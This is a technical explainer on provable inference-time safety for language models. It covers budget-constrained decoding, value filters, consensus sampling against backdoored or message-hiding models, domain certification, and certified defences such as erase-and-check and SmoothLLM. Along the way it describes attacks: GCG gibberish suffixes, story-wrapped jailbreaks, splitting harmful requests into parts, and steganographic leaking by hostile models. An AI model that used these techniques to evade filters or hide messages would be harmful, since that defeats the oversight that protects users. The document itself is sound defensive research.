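The theory assumes that safety costs are never negative, so an answer that exceeds its safety budget can't get back under it. In the example, the third sentence triggers the penalty, and no later sentence can undo it.

Making the penalty for exceeding the safety budget infinite turns the limit on the average into a limit on every answer. If a policy has even a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding the budget, its average penalty is infinite, so a policy with a finite average penalty must exceed the budget with probability zero.

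Both the tracker and the penalty matter. When Sootla and colleagues removed the penalty from their double-pendulum experiment, the results resembled those of a program with no safety limit. When they removed the tracker instead, the program left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task, apparently because it lacked information about how much budget remained.

### The two theorems

InferenceGuard's first theorem concerns the model's internal states, because a program that reads these can be smaller and faster than one that reads the text. Write $h$ and $o$ for the internal states and $V^*$ for the lowest total cost that any policy can achieve from a given point onwards. For any finite penalty,

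$$V^*(h,o,z)=\min_{y}\Big[\tilde C_{\text{task}}(h,o,z,y)+\gamma V^*(h',o',z')\Big]$$

where $h'$, $o'$ and $z'$ are the values after adding token $y$. This is a Bellman equation, the basic tool of reinforcement learning. Anyone who knew $V^*$ for every state could find the best next token by looking just one step ahead. Ji and colleagues also prove that $V^*$ rises towards its value for an infinite penalty as $n$ grows, and that a policy that is optimal for the internal states is optimal for the text too.

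The theorem assumes that the internal states determine the same costs and next states as the text, which is plausible because those states include a record of every earlier token. It also requires that, for each finite penalty, costs are bounded and never negative, and costs and transitions satisfy certain continuity conditions.

The second theorem contains the safety guarantee. If an optimal policy for the infinite penalty exists and has a finite average cost, then

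$$\Pr_{\pi^*}\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t C_{\text{safe}}\le d\Big)=1$$

This optimal policy $\pi^*$ keeps the answer within the budget with probability 1, and it has the lowest average task cost of any policy that does so.

The finite-cost condition means that it must be possible to stay within the budget. This is usually easy, because a policy may choose any token. It can answer any prompt with a short refusal, provided the cost model gives that refusal a low score.

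The guarantee is less impressive for text than for robots. A robot may slip, so even a good policy has to allow for chance, but a program that writes text gets exactly the token it chooses. The optimal policy can therefore write the most helpful answer that fits the budget. The theorem then guarantees little more than that this answer fits the budget, and the hard part is finding it. Without discounting, a finite penalty is enough, as long as it exceeds the task cost of some answer that fits the budget.

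The guarantees also depend on the cost model. If someone puts the gas question inside a story and the cost model gives working instructions a total of 8, those instructions count as safe under a budget of 10. Ji and colleagues wrote of formal safety guarantees without this qualification in their original abstract, but in the abstract of the 2026 version they specified that the guarantees are relative to the given cost model.

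### The program that runs

Nobody can calculate $V^*$ for every possible text, so InferenceGuard replaces it with a learned estimate and a search. The tracker can't guide the search by itself because it doesn't predict how much of the budget a sentence will use. With a balance of 3, for example, it doesn't show whether a sentence that has just begun will use 1 or 5 units of the budget. Ji and colleagues tried adding the tracker to two methods that choose one token at a time and found it ineffective. The tracker doesn't affect which tokens these methods choose until the budget has run out, and by then it is too late.

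InferenceGuard therefore uses a critic, a model that predicts from a partial answer how the finished answer will turn out. The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters and reads the main model's internal states along with the remaining budget. To train it, the researchers had the unmodified model write five answers to each training prompt. One part of the critic predicts whether any budget will be left at the end, and another predicts the final task cost. With the settings in the main experiments, the program works as follows:

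1. Sample 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the unmodified model.
2. Give the penalty to every continuation that has spent its budget or that the critic expects to overspend. Score the others by their task cost.
3. If every continuation gets the penalty, sample a second time while blocking tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed continuations.
4. Keep the best 32 continuations and extend them in the same way, until the answers reach 128 tokens.
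5. Return the best answer.

A simpler version has no critic and relies on the cost model's scores for the text so far. Neither version can abstain, so if every remaining answer is over the budget, the program still returns one of them.

### Results on two models

Ji and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which does, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 3,400 test prompts. The safety budget was 10. For comparison, they added safety costs to several existing methods. Some versions minimised a weighted sum, $C_{\text{task}}+\lambda C_{\text{safe}}$ with $\lambda=5$, while others used the budget tracker. They also ran ARGS, which uses a scoring model to help pick each token, guided only by the cost model.

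The table shows the share of answers within the budget, the average helpfulness score from the reward model, and the average time per answer.

| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: helpfulness | Alpaca: seconds | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: helpfulness | Beaver: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.89% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-200, weighted sum | 54.2% | 5.25 | 58 | 85.8% | 6.61 | 58 |
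| Best-of-200, budget tracker | 60.07% | 7.51 | 58 | 97.76% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beam search, budget tracker | 58.89% | 8.29 | 39 | 97.36% | 10.31 | 39 |
| ARGS, cost model only | 81.6% | 0.19 | 78 | 98.4% | 0.01 | 90 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.14% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

The results support the argument against limiting only the average safety cost. On Alpaca, best-of-500 with the weighted sum had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard without the critic (−1.27 compared with −0.63), but only 52% of its answers were within the budget, compared with 88% of InferenceGuard's.

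The second round of sampling seems to account for most of InferenceGuard's advantage on Alpaca. Beam search with the tracker used the same number and length of continuations but had no second round, and it scored 29 percentage points lower than InferenceGuard without the critic. Adding the critic raised InferenceGuard's score by three points. On Beaver, which more often produces acceptable text on the first attempt, even best-of-200 with the tracker came close to 98%.

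The perfect score on Beaver is a test result and doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If all 3,400 test prompts were a random sample and none led to an answer over the budget, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would extend to about 0.11%, or one answer in 900. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so the experiment can't reveal harm that this model misses. A low cost also doesn't mean that an answer is useful. Many of the ARGS answers within the budget were very short, and the published examples are barely coherent.

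When answers were limited to 128 tokens, InferenceGuard with the critic took 71 seconds per answer on Alpaca, about 65 times as long as the unmodified model.

A developer could choose the weight $\lambda$ more carefully than these comparisons did. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate it from a small calibration set. For best-of-N, their weight corresponds to the solution of the problem with a limit on average cost. For methods that choose one token at a time, they describe it as a principled heuristic without an exact guarantee. Even with the best weight, a limit on average cost would not limit the cost of each individual answer.

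### Why a method proved almost surely safe scored 91%

About 305 of 3,400 answers would exceed the budget at Alpaca's failure rate. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the optimal policy. The program only approximates that policy and can fail in several ways.

One problem is that the program can choose only from the continuations it samples. Suppose a prompt leads Alpaca to write an acceptable continuation 1% of the time. The chance that all 128 samples are unacceptable is then $0.99^{128}$, or 28%, and a second independent round would reduce it to 8%. An optimal policy would write the acceptable continuation however unlikely the original model was to produce it. This reliance on sampling may be why the same program did so much better on Beaver.

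The critic is another source of error. The theorem's $V^*$ describes the best possible way to finish an answer, but the critic learns how the unmodified model tends to finish it. It may therefore reject an opening that could still have led to an answer within the budget. It also accepts any continuation whose estimated risk of exceeding the budget is below 50%, even if that risk is 49%.

Small errors can add up over an answer. InferenceGuard makes four rounds of choices to write 128 tokens, and if each round independently had a 2% chance of a fatal mistake, about 8% of answers would fail. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which controls robots but also includes the remaining budget in the state, acknowledges this problem. Its guarantee covers one decision in a given situation, and extending it to a whole run would require limits on the errors in every situation the robot could reach and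 a proof that links the separate decisions.

The finite penalty probably matters less, because in InferenceGuard's search it only has to be large enough to rank unacceptable continuations below acceptable ones. It can cause more trouble in training. Sootla and colleagues found that raising the penalty to 100 reduced violations in the pendulum task, but penalties of 10,000 or more brought some of them back. They attribute this to numerical problems.

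A much simpler program could meet the budget every time by adding up the cost of each finished answer and replacing any answer over the budget with a fixed refusal that the cost model accepts. This guarantee would hold for the program that actually runs, and proving it would need no reinforcement learning theory. But users would get more refusals, so the practical benefit of steering is that more of them get a proper answer. On Alpaca, the simple program would refuse about 71% of the test prompts by itself, but only 9% if InferenceGuard wrote the answers first.

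Neither program can correct the cost model's mistakes. The proof also assumes that safety costs are never negative, but many of the average costs in the experiments are. If a developer lets negative scores count towards the total, harmless text can increase the remaining budget. For instance, an opening paragraph with a cost of −8 followed by gas instructions with a cost of 15 gives a total of 7, which is within the limit. Setting negative scores to zero would prevent this.

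The second theorem makes no assumption about who wrote the prompt, but a jailbreak may still cause the cost model to misjudge safety. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks for future work, including whether their guarantees would still hold.

A larger search may not help either, since InferenceGuard looks for the most helpful answer among those that pass the safety check. Wachi and colleagues tested this kind of selection in best-of-N. They gave Qwen2.5-7B harmful and adversarial prompts, filtered its answers with Llama Guard, and returned the one with the highest reward. With one reward model, the share of returned answers that a second classifier labeled harmful rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. Their theory doesn't cover step-by-step searches like InferenceGuard's. They suspect such searches could make the problem worse but haven't tested this.

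A budget can give a guarantee for the program as actually run if the software can calculate exactly how much of the budget it has used. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, uses its budget to limit how much more likely each token choice can be than under a safe model. Adding up these limits proves that no complete answer is more than $e^K$ times as likely as under the safe model, where $K$ is the total budget. The proof doesn't need a critic, but the guarantee is only as good as the safe model.

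### Intervening only where needed

Steering can also spoil answers that would have been harmless anyway. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, try to leave such answers alone. Their method depends on the value $V_t$ of a partial answer, which is the probability that the original model would finish it safely. The filter removes every next token whose value would be below a threshold $c$ and rescales the probabilities of the others:

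$$\pi_c(y_t)=\frac{\pi(y_t)\,\mathbf 1\{V_t\ge c\}}{\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,\mathbf 1\{V(y)\ge c\}}$$

Here, $\pi$ is the original model's probability, $V(y)$ is the value after adding token $y$, and $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the assistant opens its answer to the gas question with "Sorry" (value 0.99) 90% of the time and "Sure" (value 0.2) 10% of the time. With $c=0.5$, the filter removes "Sure" and changes the rest of the answer only if a later token has a value below 0.5.

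Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the filtered model is at least as likely as the original to give a safe answer to each prompt. Its probability of finishing safely is also at least $c$ at every point in the answer.

Exact values would achieve much more, making the method almost surely safe. A finished answer has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, so any threshold above zero would stop the last token of a harmful answer. Once the filter had found an acceptable first token, it wouldn't get stuck, because a partial answer's value is the average over its possible next tokens, so at least one of them must have a value that high. Real systems, however, have to estimate these values.

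The more distinctive theorem limits unnecessary interventions, in which the filter rejects a token from an answer that would have been safe. Suppose the original model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, and let $q$ be the probability that an answer's value ever falls below $c$. When this happens, the answer ends harmfully with probability at least $1-c$. Harmful answers have a total probability of only $1-p$, so

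$$q\le\frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

At most a share $c$ of the answers that fall below the threshold end safely. Dividing their probability by $p$ gives the limit on the share of safe answers that the filter changes:

$$\frac{cq}{p}\le\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If 90% of the original model's answers are safe, a threshold of 0.5 changes at most 11% of the safe ones, and a threshold of 0.8 changes at most 44%. The published theorem averages this limit over prompts.

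All of these results can fail when the values are estimated. Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit on unnecessary interventions by using conformal risk control to choose $c$ using a held-out set of safe answers. Their formal guarantee for the working system therefore limits how often it intervenes on safe answers, but not how often it lets harmful answers through.

Some errors affect the filter less than they affect methods that adjust every token's probability. Controlled decoding, for example, multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V_t}$. If the estimated values are off by up to $\eta$, this can shift as much as $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ of the total probability to the wrong tokens. With $\lambda=10$ and $\eta=0.1$, that is 46%. The same errors have no effect on the filter if every token's true value is more than 0.1 from the threshold. But if a very likely token is close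 to the threshold, a small error can make the filter wrongly remove or keep it.

In practice, a small network reads the model's internal states and estimates the values. The program draws several candidate tokens and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimated value, so it can't abstain either. The table shows the share of answers that the judge labelled harmless in a test of robustness to estimation errors. For the last column, the researchers added random noise to the estimates, with twice their standard deviation.

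| Prompts | Original model | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Value filter with noisy estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

The filter did better than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons at different noise levels, though many differences were small compared with standard errors of about two percentage points. The settings were also far from selective, allowing unnecessary interventions in up to 45% of safe answers for HH-RLHF, 65% for BeaverTails and 85% for PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers ran controlled decoding at the weakest setting from the main experiments to match the filter's estimated threshold.

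The main experiments compared the methods over a range of settings. At similar levels of safety, the filter's answers stayed closer to the original model's than the other methods' answers did, and were about as helpful or more helpful. The same language model labelled the critic's training data and judged the final answers, so it could have missed the same kinds of harm in both.

InferenceGuard's critic and the value filter both need access to a model's internal states, which customers of a closed model don't have. *Safety Game* describes an alternative that doesn't need this access. It treats the choice between safe but uninformative answers and helpful but riskier ones as a game between two players, then calculates the best balance with a standard optimisation program. Its experiments are a proof of concept for this approach.

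## Proofs that compare the probabilities of several models

InferenceGuard and the value filter both rely on a judge that can recognise harm by reading an answer. But a model could hide a stolen password in the wording of a friendly email, or plant a security flaw in a long program. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that no person or software, however capable, can reliably find such content from the answer alone.

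A model can hide messages in its text because it draws its tokens at random. Software with a secret key can make those draws encode a message while they still look random to anyone without the key. However, a model hiding a message is very likely to write that exact text, while an ordinary model could have given many other plausible answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore compare how likely several models are to give the same answer.

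These proofs start from the case where two models independently write the same answer. Returning that answer is reasonable even if one of the models is malicious, because the other wrote it too. Long answers almost never match exactly, but it's enough that the second model was about as likely as the first to write the answer.

### Consensus sampling

The operator chooses $k$ models, a number $s$ of them to rely on, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. The operator doesn't need to know which $s$ models are safe. Consensus sampling then works as follows:

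1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it write an answer $y$.
2. Calculate each model's probability of giving $y$, and sort these probabilities from lowest to highest, $p_{(1)}(y)\le\dots\le p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. Return $y$ with probability

$$\alpha(y)=\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(y)}$$

4. Otherwise, discard $y$ and start again. After $R$ rounds without success, abstain.

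The fraction is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities divided by the average of all $k$. If every model is equally likely to give the answer, the fraction equals 1 and the system always returns the answer. With three models and $s=2$, an answer that only one model would ever write has a fraction of zero, so the system never returns it.

This rule also rejects good answers that only one model could have written. Kalai and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because the one model capable of writing such an answer may also be the malicious one. They cite a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted as a standard. It looked like the most elegant design available, but years later it turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

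The proof of the risk bound is short. The denominator of $\alpha(y)$ is the probability of drawing $y$ in a given round, so multiplying it by $\alpha(y)$ leaves the numerator:

$$\Pr(\text{a round returns }y)=\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)$$

The average of the $s$ lowest probabilities is at most the average over any $s$ models, including the $s$ models that are safest overall. Summing over all harmful answers shows that the probability that a round returns one of them is at most the average risk of those $s$ safest models. There are at most $R$ rounds, so the total risk is at most $R$ times that average. The proof works for any set of harmful answers, including answers that nobody could identify as harmful.

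Suppose an operator runs three models with $s=2$. Two are safe and give a harmful answer once in a million times. Their overlap, the probability that their distributions share, is

$$\Delta=\sum_y\min\{p_1(y),p_2(y)\}=0.6$$

Identical models would have an overlap of 1, and models with no answers in common an overlap of 0. The third model is hostile and never gives an answer that either safe model could give. For any answer from a safe model, the two lowest probabilities are therefore zero and the smaller of the safe models' probabilities. The acceptance rate per round is

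$$Z=\frac{0+0.6}{2}=0.3$$

With ten rounds, the risk is at most one in 100,000, and the system abstains with probability $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. Twenty rounds double the risk bound to one in 50,000 and cut abstention to 0.08%. The hostile model can't cause more abstention, because sharing no answers with the safe models is already its most disruptive strategy.

Although the bound doubles, the actual risk barely changes. Running more rounds makes an answer more likely but doesn't change which answers the system favours. For a known acceptance rate, the exact calculation gives a tighter limit:

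$$\frac{1-(1-Z)^R}{Z}\times\text{average risk of the safest }s\text{ models}$$

In the example, this limit is 3.2 in a million after ten rounds and 3.3 in a million after twenty. The simpler bound is still useful because the factor $R$ holds for every prompt, while $Z$ varies by prompt and the operator may not know it. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other way of combining the same models can reduce abstention without raising the worst-case risk relative to the safest $s$ models.

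The method also limits how much information a hostile model can pass on. For a fixed prompt, one answer can reveal at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits beyond what the safe models would reveal, or about 3.5 bits for $R = 10$ rounds. These bits add up over repeated requests, so a hostile model could still leak a long secret.

Kalai and colleagues ran a small experiment with Janus-Pro-7B, an open-weight image generator. Two sources ran the model normally, and a third used it to hide a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four.

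With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate still extends to 12%. The test was also easy. The two honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the hostile source gave its own image a probability of one, which made the image stand out as much as possible. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check.

### Models that fail differently but answer alike

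The bound is only useful if enough of the models are safe on the given prompt. Suppose a jailbreak makes one of the two safe models give instructions for the gas half the time. The average risk of the safest two models rises to about 25%, and the ten-round bound becomes 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The operator could set $s=1$ and rely only on the safest model, but then a hostile model could force the system to abstain every time. The guarantee against excessive abstention requires a majority of the models to be safe.

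These proofs are more promising against backdoors, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than $k-s$ of the models. But experiments on accuracy suggest that models share weaknesses besides jailbreaks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered difficult questions. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on one set of mathematics problems, but only 77% of the time on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that 13.4% of unanimous first-round votes on medical questions were wrong, and 79% on expert-level questions. Both studies suggest that agreement is least reliable on hard questions, though neither measured harmful answers.

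Using models from different developers should make shared failures less likely, but it also tends to reduce the models' overlap. Measurements of overlap come from an earlier method that Kalai and colleagues built on. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) trained two models on separate halves of a dataset, with each copyrighted work in only one half. They combined the models by giving each output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. If each model reproduces a different memorised text half the time and they otherwise behave identically, the combined model never reproduces either text.

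For two language models with 350 million parameters, the penalty for requiring agreement averaged 0.228 bits per token, which corresponds to an overlap of about 85% in their choice of the next token. With 125 million parameters, the penalty was 0.508 bits, or an overlap of about 70%. If the larger models' overlap shrank by the same factor with every token, it would be about one in seven million for a 100-token answer. A system with these two safe models and an adversarial third model would need around ten million rounds to answer even half the time, and its risk bound would be useless.

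That estimate is pessimistic. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model tends to continue in the style an answer began in, even one it would rarely have chosen, so small differences in style don't necessarily accumulate. The larger models also agreed more than the smaller ones. But the models in each pair shared a training method and drew on the same dataset, and models from rival companies may well agree less.

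Overlap is easier to achieve when few answers are possible, as in a yes-or-no decision or a request for a chemical formula. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest building the models around a small trusted model that is too weak to hide sophisticated messages. Large models could give it hints or check its answers. Another option is to multiply the acceptance probability by $2^L$, capping the result at 1. This makes abstention less common but multiplies the risk bound by the same factor.

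Repeated use is a problem even with good overlap, because each bound covers one answer to one prompt. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the copyright guarantee of Vyas and colleagues and still enable verbatim copying, and points out that the guarantee doesn't extend to many prompts used together. Similarly, if someone splits the gas question into harmless-looking parts, the safe models may answer each part, and consensus sampling would then be unlikely to withhold the answers.

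The other practical obstacle is access to the models' probabilities. Consensus sampling needs every model's probability for every candidate answer, including answers that another model wrote. Most of the interfaces that Chauvin and colleagues surveyed return no token probabilities, and an interface that returns them only for its own model's answers isn't enough. A company could run the method on several of its own closed models, but those models may share training data and therefore the same flaws.

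### Always returning an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that frequent abstention makes consensus sampling impractical, and that hostile models can make it worse. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same $R$ rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If every round fails, it shortlists up to $s$ rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then adds up the $k-s$ highest probabilities that models gave each shortlisted answer and returns the answer with the largest total, so it never abstains.

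Write $\mu$ for the average risk of the safest $s$ models and $\rho$ for the probability that the fallback returns a harmful answer. The overall risk is then at most

$$R\mu+(1-Z)^R\rho$$

The first term is the consensus sampling bound. The second is the original probability of abstaining, multiplied by the risk of the answer that now replaces abstention. The only limit the proof places on $\rho$ is that it can't exceed 1. In the three-model example with ten rounds, the guaranteed limit rises from 0.001% to about 2.8%, although the true risk may be far lower.

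The paper calls the second term negligible because it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. This is true for a fixed acceptance rate, but how quickly it shrinks depends on the overlap. Fifty rounds reduce the term to at most one in 56 million when the overlap is 0.6, but can leave it as high as 78% when the overlap is 0.01. The method therefore avoids abstaining by assuming that the safe models form a majority and overlap substantially, and it offers little assurance on prompts where they disagree.

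In the experiments, the safe models' distributions came from the outputs of three Qwen models on harmful requests, and altered versions of those distributions simulated hostile models. The experiments measured the share of returned answers that came from safe models, without judging whether the answers were harmful. The table adds the share that came from hostile models, which is what remains after answers from safe models and abstentions.

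| Setting | Method | From a safe model | From a hostile model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Consensus sampling | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% |
| Safe majority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.88% | 17.12% | 0% |
| Hostile models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% |
| Hostile models collude | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.90% | 32.10% | 0% |

The paper presents these results as a fivefold improvement in safety, a figure that counts every abstention as a failure. Reliable Consensus Sampling returned a larger share of its answers from safe models, but it also returned answers from hostile models about twice as often per request. This may be a good trade for a mathematics question, where the user can check the result, but for a question about poisonous gas, no answer is much better than an answer from a hostile model.

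A compromise in the same paper is to flip a coin after the last failed round to decide whether to abstain or use the fallback. This halves the second term of the bound. Another variant, for closed models whose probabilities aren't available, has each model rate the candidates instead. The proof depends on the actual probabilities with which the models write their answers, so it doesn't cover this variant.

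### Keeping a model to one subject

Many businesses need an assistant for only one subject. A health service's chatbot, for example, has no reason to explain how to make poisonous gas or commit tax fraud. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that limits the probability that such an assistant gives any particular off-topic answer, whatever the prompt.

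Their method, VALID, compares a capable main model $L$ with a small guide model $G$ that has learned only from texts on the permitted subject. It has three steps:

1. The main model writes an answer $y$ with $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$.
2. The system returns the answer if

$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN$$

3. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times in all, and then abstains.

Here $k$ is a threshold that the operator chooses, not the number of models. The system rejects an answer that is far more likely under the main model than under the guide. The guide does not receive the prompt, so rewording the question does not change $G(y)$.

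This gives a bound on the combined system $M$. An answer can pass only if $L(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}G(y)$, which limits how often the main model writes it in any one attempt. With up to $T$ attempts,

$$\forall x:\quad M(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}\,T\,G(y)$$

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no jailbreak can raise the limit. Suppose an instruction for making the gas has ten tokens, and the health chatbot's guide gives each of them a probability of about one in 1,000, or $2^{-10}$. With $k=5$ and one attempt, the limit is

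$$2^{50}\times2^{-100}=2^{-50}$$

or about one in a quadrillion. An effective jailbreak would make the main model very likely to write the instruction, but the ratio would then be too high and the system would reject it. To get this exact instruction past the check, an attacker has to find a prompt that keeps it extremely unlikely. For a ten-token health answer to which the guide gives $2^{-4}$ per token, the formula gives a limit above 1, so the bound doesn't restrict it.

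The limit applies to each exact answer separately, which is a serious weakness because the same instructions can be worded in many ways, and the limits for all the wordings add up. About a quadrillion wordings with the limit above would bring the total close to 1, and the number of possible wordings grows exponentially with length. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every forbidden answer or calculate the total, so they report the largest limit in a finite test set of off-topic answers. A certificate of one in 100,000 therefore means that no single answer in that set is more likely than that, but the chatbot could still go off topic more than once in 100,000 replies.

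The researchers tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set the threshold so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. In all three cases, at least 95% of the off-topic test texts then had a limit below one in ten billion.

For medical questions, the main model was Llama 3-8B and the guide had only 184 million parameters. The off-topic texts were questions and answers on subjects such as geography. Stricter certificates made the system less useful. With one attempt and a certificate of one in 100,000, the system wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers. The table shows scores on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, counting an answer as correct only if the system also accepted it.

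| Largest limit in the off-topic test set | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| One in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| One in ten billion | 47.7% |

Allowing more attempts recovers some of the rejected answers, and the bound rises only in proportion to $T$. The guide takes fairly little compute to train and run because it doesn't need to write well. It only has to assign higher probability to on-topic text than to off-topic text.

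Because the guide isn't given the question, it may accept an answer that fits the subject but not the conversation. In Emde and colleagues' example, a tax chatbot could correctly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, and give the same answer when asked how often to shower. Training the main model to repeat the question in its answer would help. An attacker might also get the main model to start its output with a string of symbols that the guide happens to assign a high probability, followed by the forbidden content. The bound accounts for this only by being higher for that text.

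The guide also captures little of a text's meaning. It may give similar probabilities to a correct dose of a medicine and a dangerous one, so the certificate concerns an answer's subject, not its safety. The method therefore suits narrow applications whose subject is far from anything harmful. A chemistry tutor's guide could easily assign a high probability to instructions for the gas, and a general assistant's guide would have to cover nearly every subject, so it could flag few answers as off topic.

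VALID requires less access than consensus sampling. It needs the main model's probabilities only for answers that the model has just written, and the operator can train the guide. A business that builds on a closed model could therefore use VALID, provided the interface returns those probabilities and the model's developer doesn't change how it calculates them.

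## Certificates for filters that face altered prompts

VALID's bound holds for every prompt because its guide doesn't take the prompt as input. A guard classifier that screens prompts must do so, and an attacker can defeat it by adding a few tokens. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained a small classifier that flagged all 120 harmful prompts in its test set. They then attacked it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's gradients to choose extra tokens that usually look like gibberish. When they added 20 of these tokens to the end of each harmful prompt, the classifier flagged none of them.

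### Deleting what the attacker added

Their defence, erase-and-check, runs the filter on shortened versions of the prompt as well as the original. Against additions at the end, it works as follows:

1. Screen the full prompt.
2. Delete the last token and screen the rest, then delete the last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ tokens.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any version.

Suppose someone sends the plain gas question followed by 12 tokens of gibberish. Deleting 12 tokens leaves the plain question. If the filter flags that question, erase-and-check has to block the altered prompt, whatever the 12 tokens were. For a harmful prompt $x$ and any addition $a$ of at most $d$ tokens,

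$$\Pr[\text{erase-and-check blocks }x+a]\ \ge\ \Pr[\text{the filter flags }x]$$

The same inequality holds on average over a set of harmful prompts. The certified detection rate for altered prompts is therefore the filter's detection rate on unaltered ones, which a developer can measure without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with their trained classifier. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than $10^{100}$ endings of 20 tokens. The certificate covers all of them, including any that an adaptive attacker designs against this defence.

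The 100% is still only the underlying filter's result on 120 test prompts, which came from the same collection as the training prompts. Even for new prompts of that kind, the 95% confidence interval for the share the filter misses extends to 3%.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a certificate against added endings has to hold for every length up to the limit. A defence that always deletes the last two tokens might stop every two-token addition and still fail against a single added token. Erase-and-check meets this requirement because it tries each length. If the limit is 20 tokens, the certificate does not cover a 21-token addition, although the filter may still catch the prompt.

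### The cost of more checks

With a limit of 20 tokens, erase-and-check runs the filter 21 times per prompt, and one false alarm is enough to block a harmless request. If each check wrongly flagged a harmless text 1% of the time, independently of the others, the share of harmless prompts blocked would be

$$1-0.99^{21}\approx 19\%$$

The measured figures were much lower, about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with the trained classifier. Shortened versions of one prompt are very similar, so the filter tends to get them all right or all wrong. Kumar and colleagues also included shortened harmless prompts in the classifier's training data, and told Llama 2 to pass requests that were too short or incomplete to judge. Some errors are still hard to avoid. "How do I make poisonous gas detectors more sensitive?" is harmless, but deleting its last three words leaves the harmful request "How do I make poisonous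 gas".

Additions elsewhere in the prompt require far more checks, because the defence doesn't know where to delete. The harmful prompts in the experiments averaged 16 tokens. If an attacker adds 20, the number of versions to screen depends on where the tokens can go:

| Where the 20 added tokens can be | Versions to screen |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 55 billion |

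The trained classifier is small and fast, so allowing for a single added block of up to 20 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Allowing for only six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. A faster method, which screens a random 30% of the shortened prompts, caught over 90% of GCG attacks at the end of the prompt, but it has no certificate because it may skip the shortened prompt that has all the added tokens removed.

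### Random changes and a vote

SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits the fragility of GCG's strings. Changing about 10% of the characters in such a string often reduced the attack's success rate to around 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM therefore makes $N$ copies of each prompt, replaces some randomly chosen characters in each copy, and has the model answer them all. A judge labels the answers, and the system returns one that agrees with the majority.

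Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the answer to one altered copy is harmless. The random changes to each copy are independent, so the probability that the vote stops the attack is

$$\Pr[\text{defence succeeds}]=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom Nt\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

This is the probability that at least half of the $N$ answers are harmless. With ten copies and $\alpha=80\%$, it is 99.4%. With $\alpha=40\%$, it is 37%, so voting makes a weak defence worse.

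To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of the string's characters have changed. Then $\alpha$ is the chance that random replacements change at least $k$ characters. They call $k$-instability a simplifying assumption, and it is a strong one, since a single attack that succeeds after $k$ changes would violate it.

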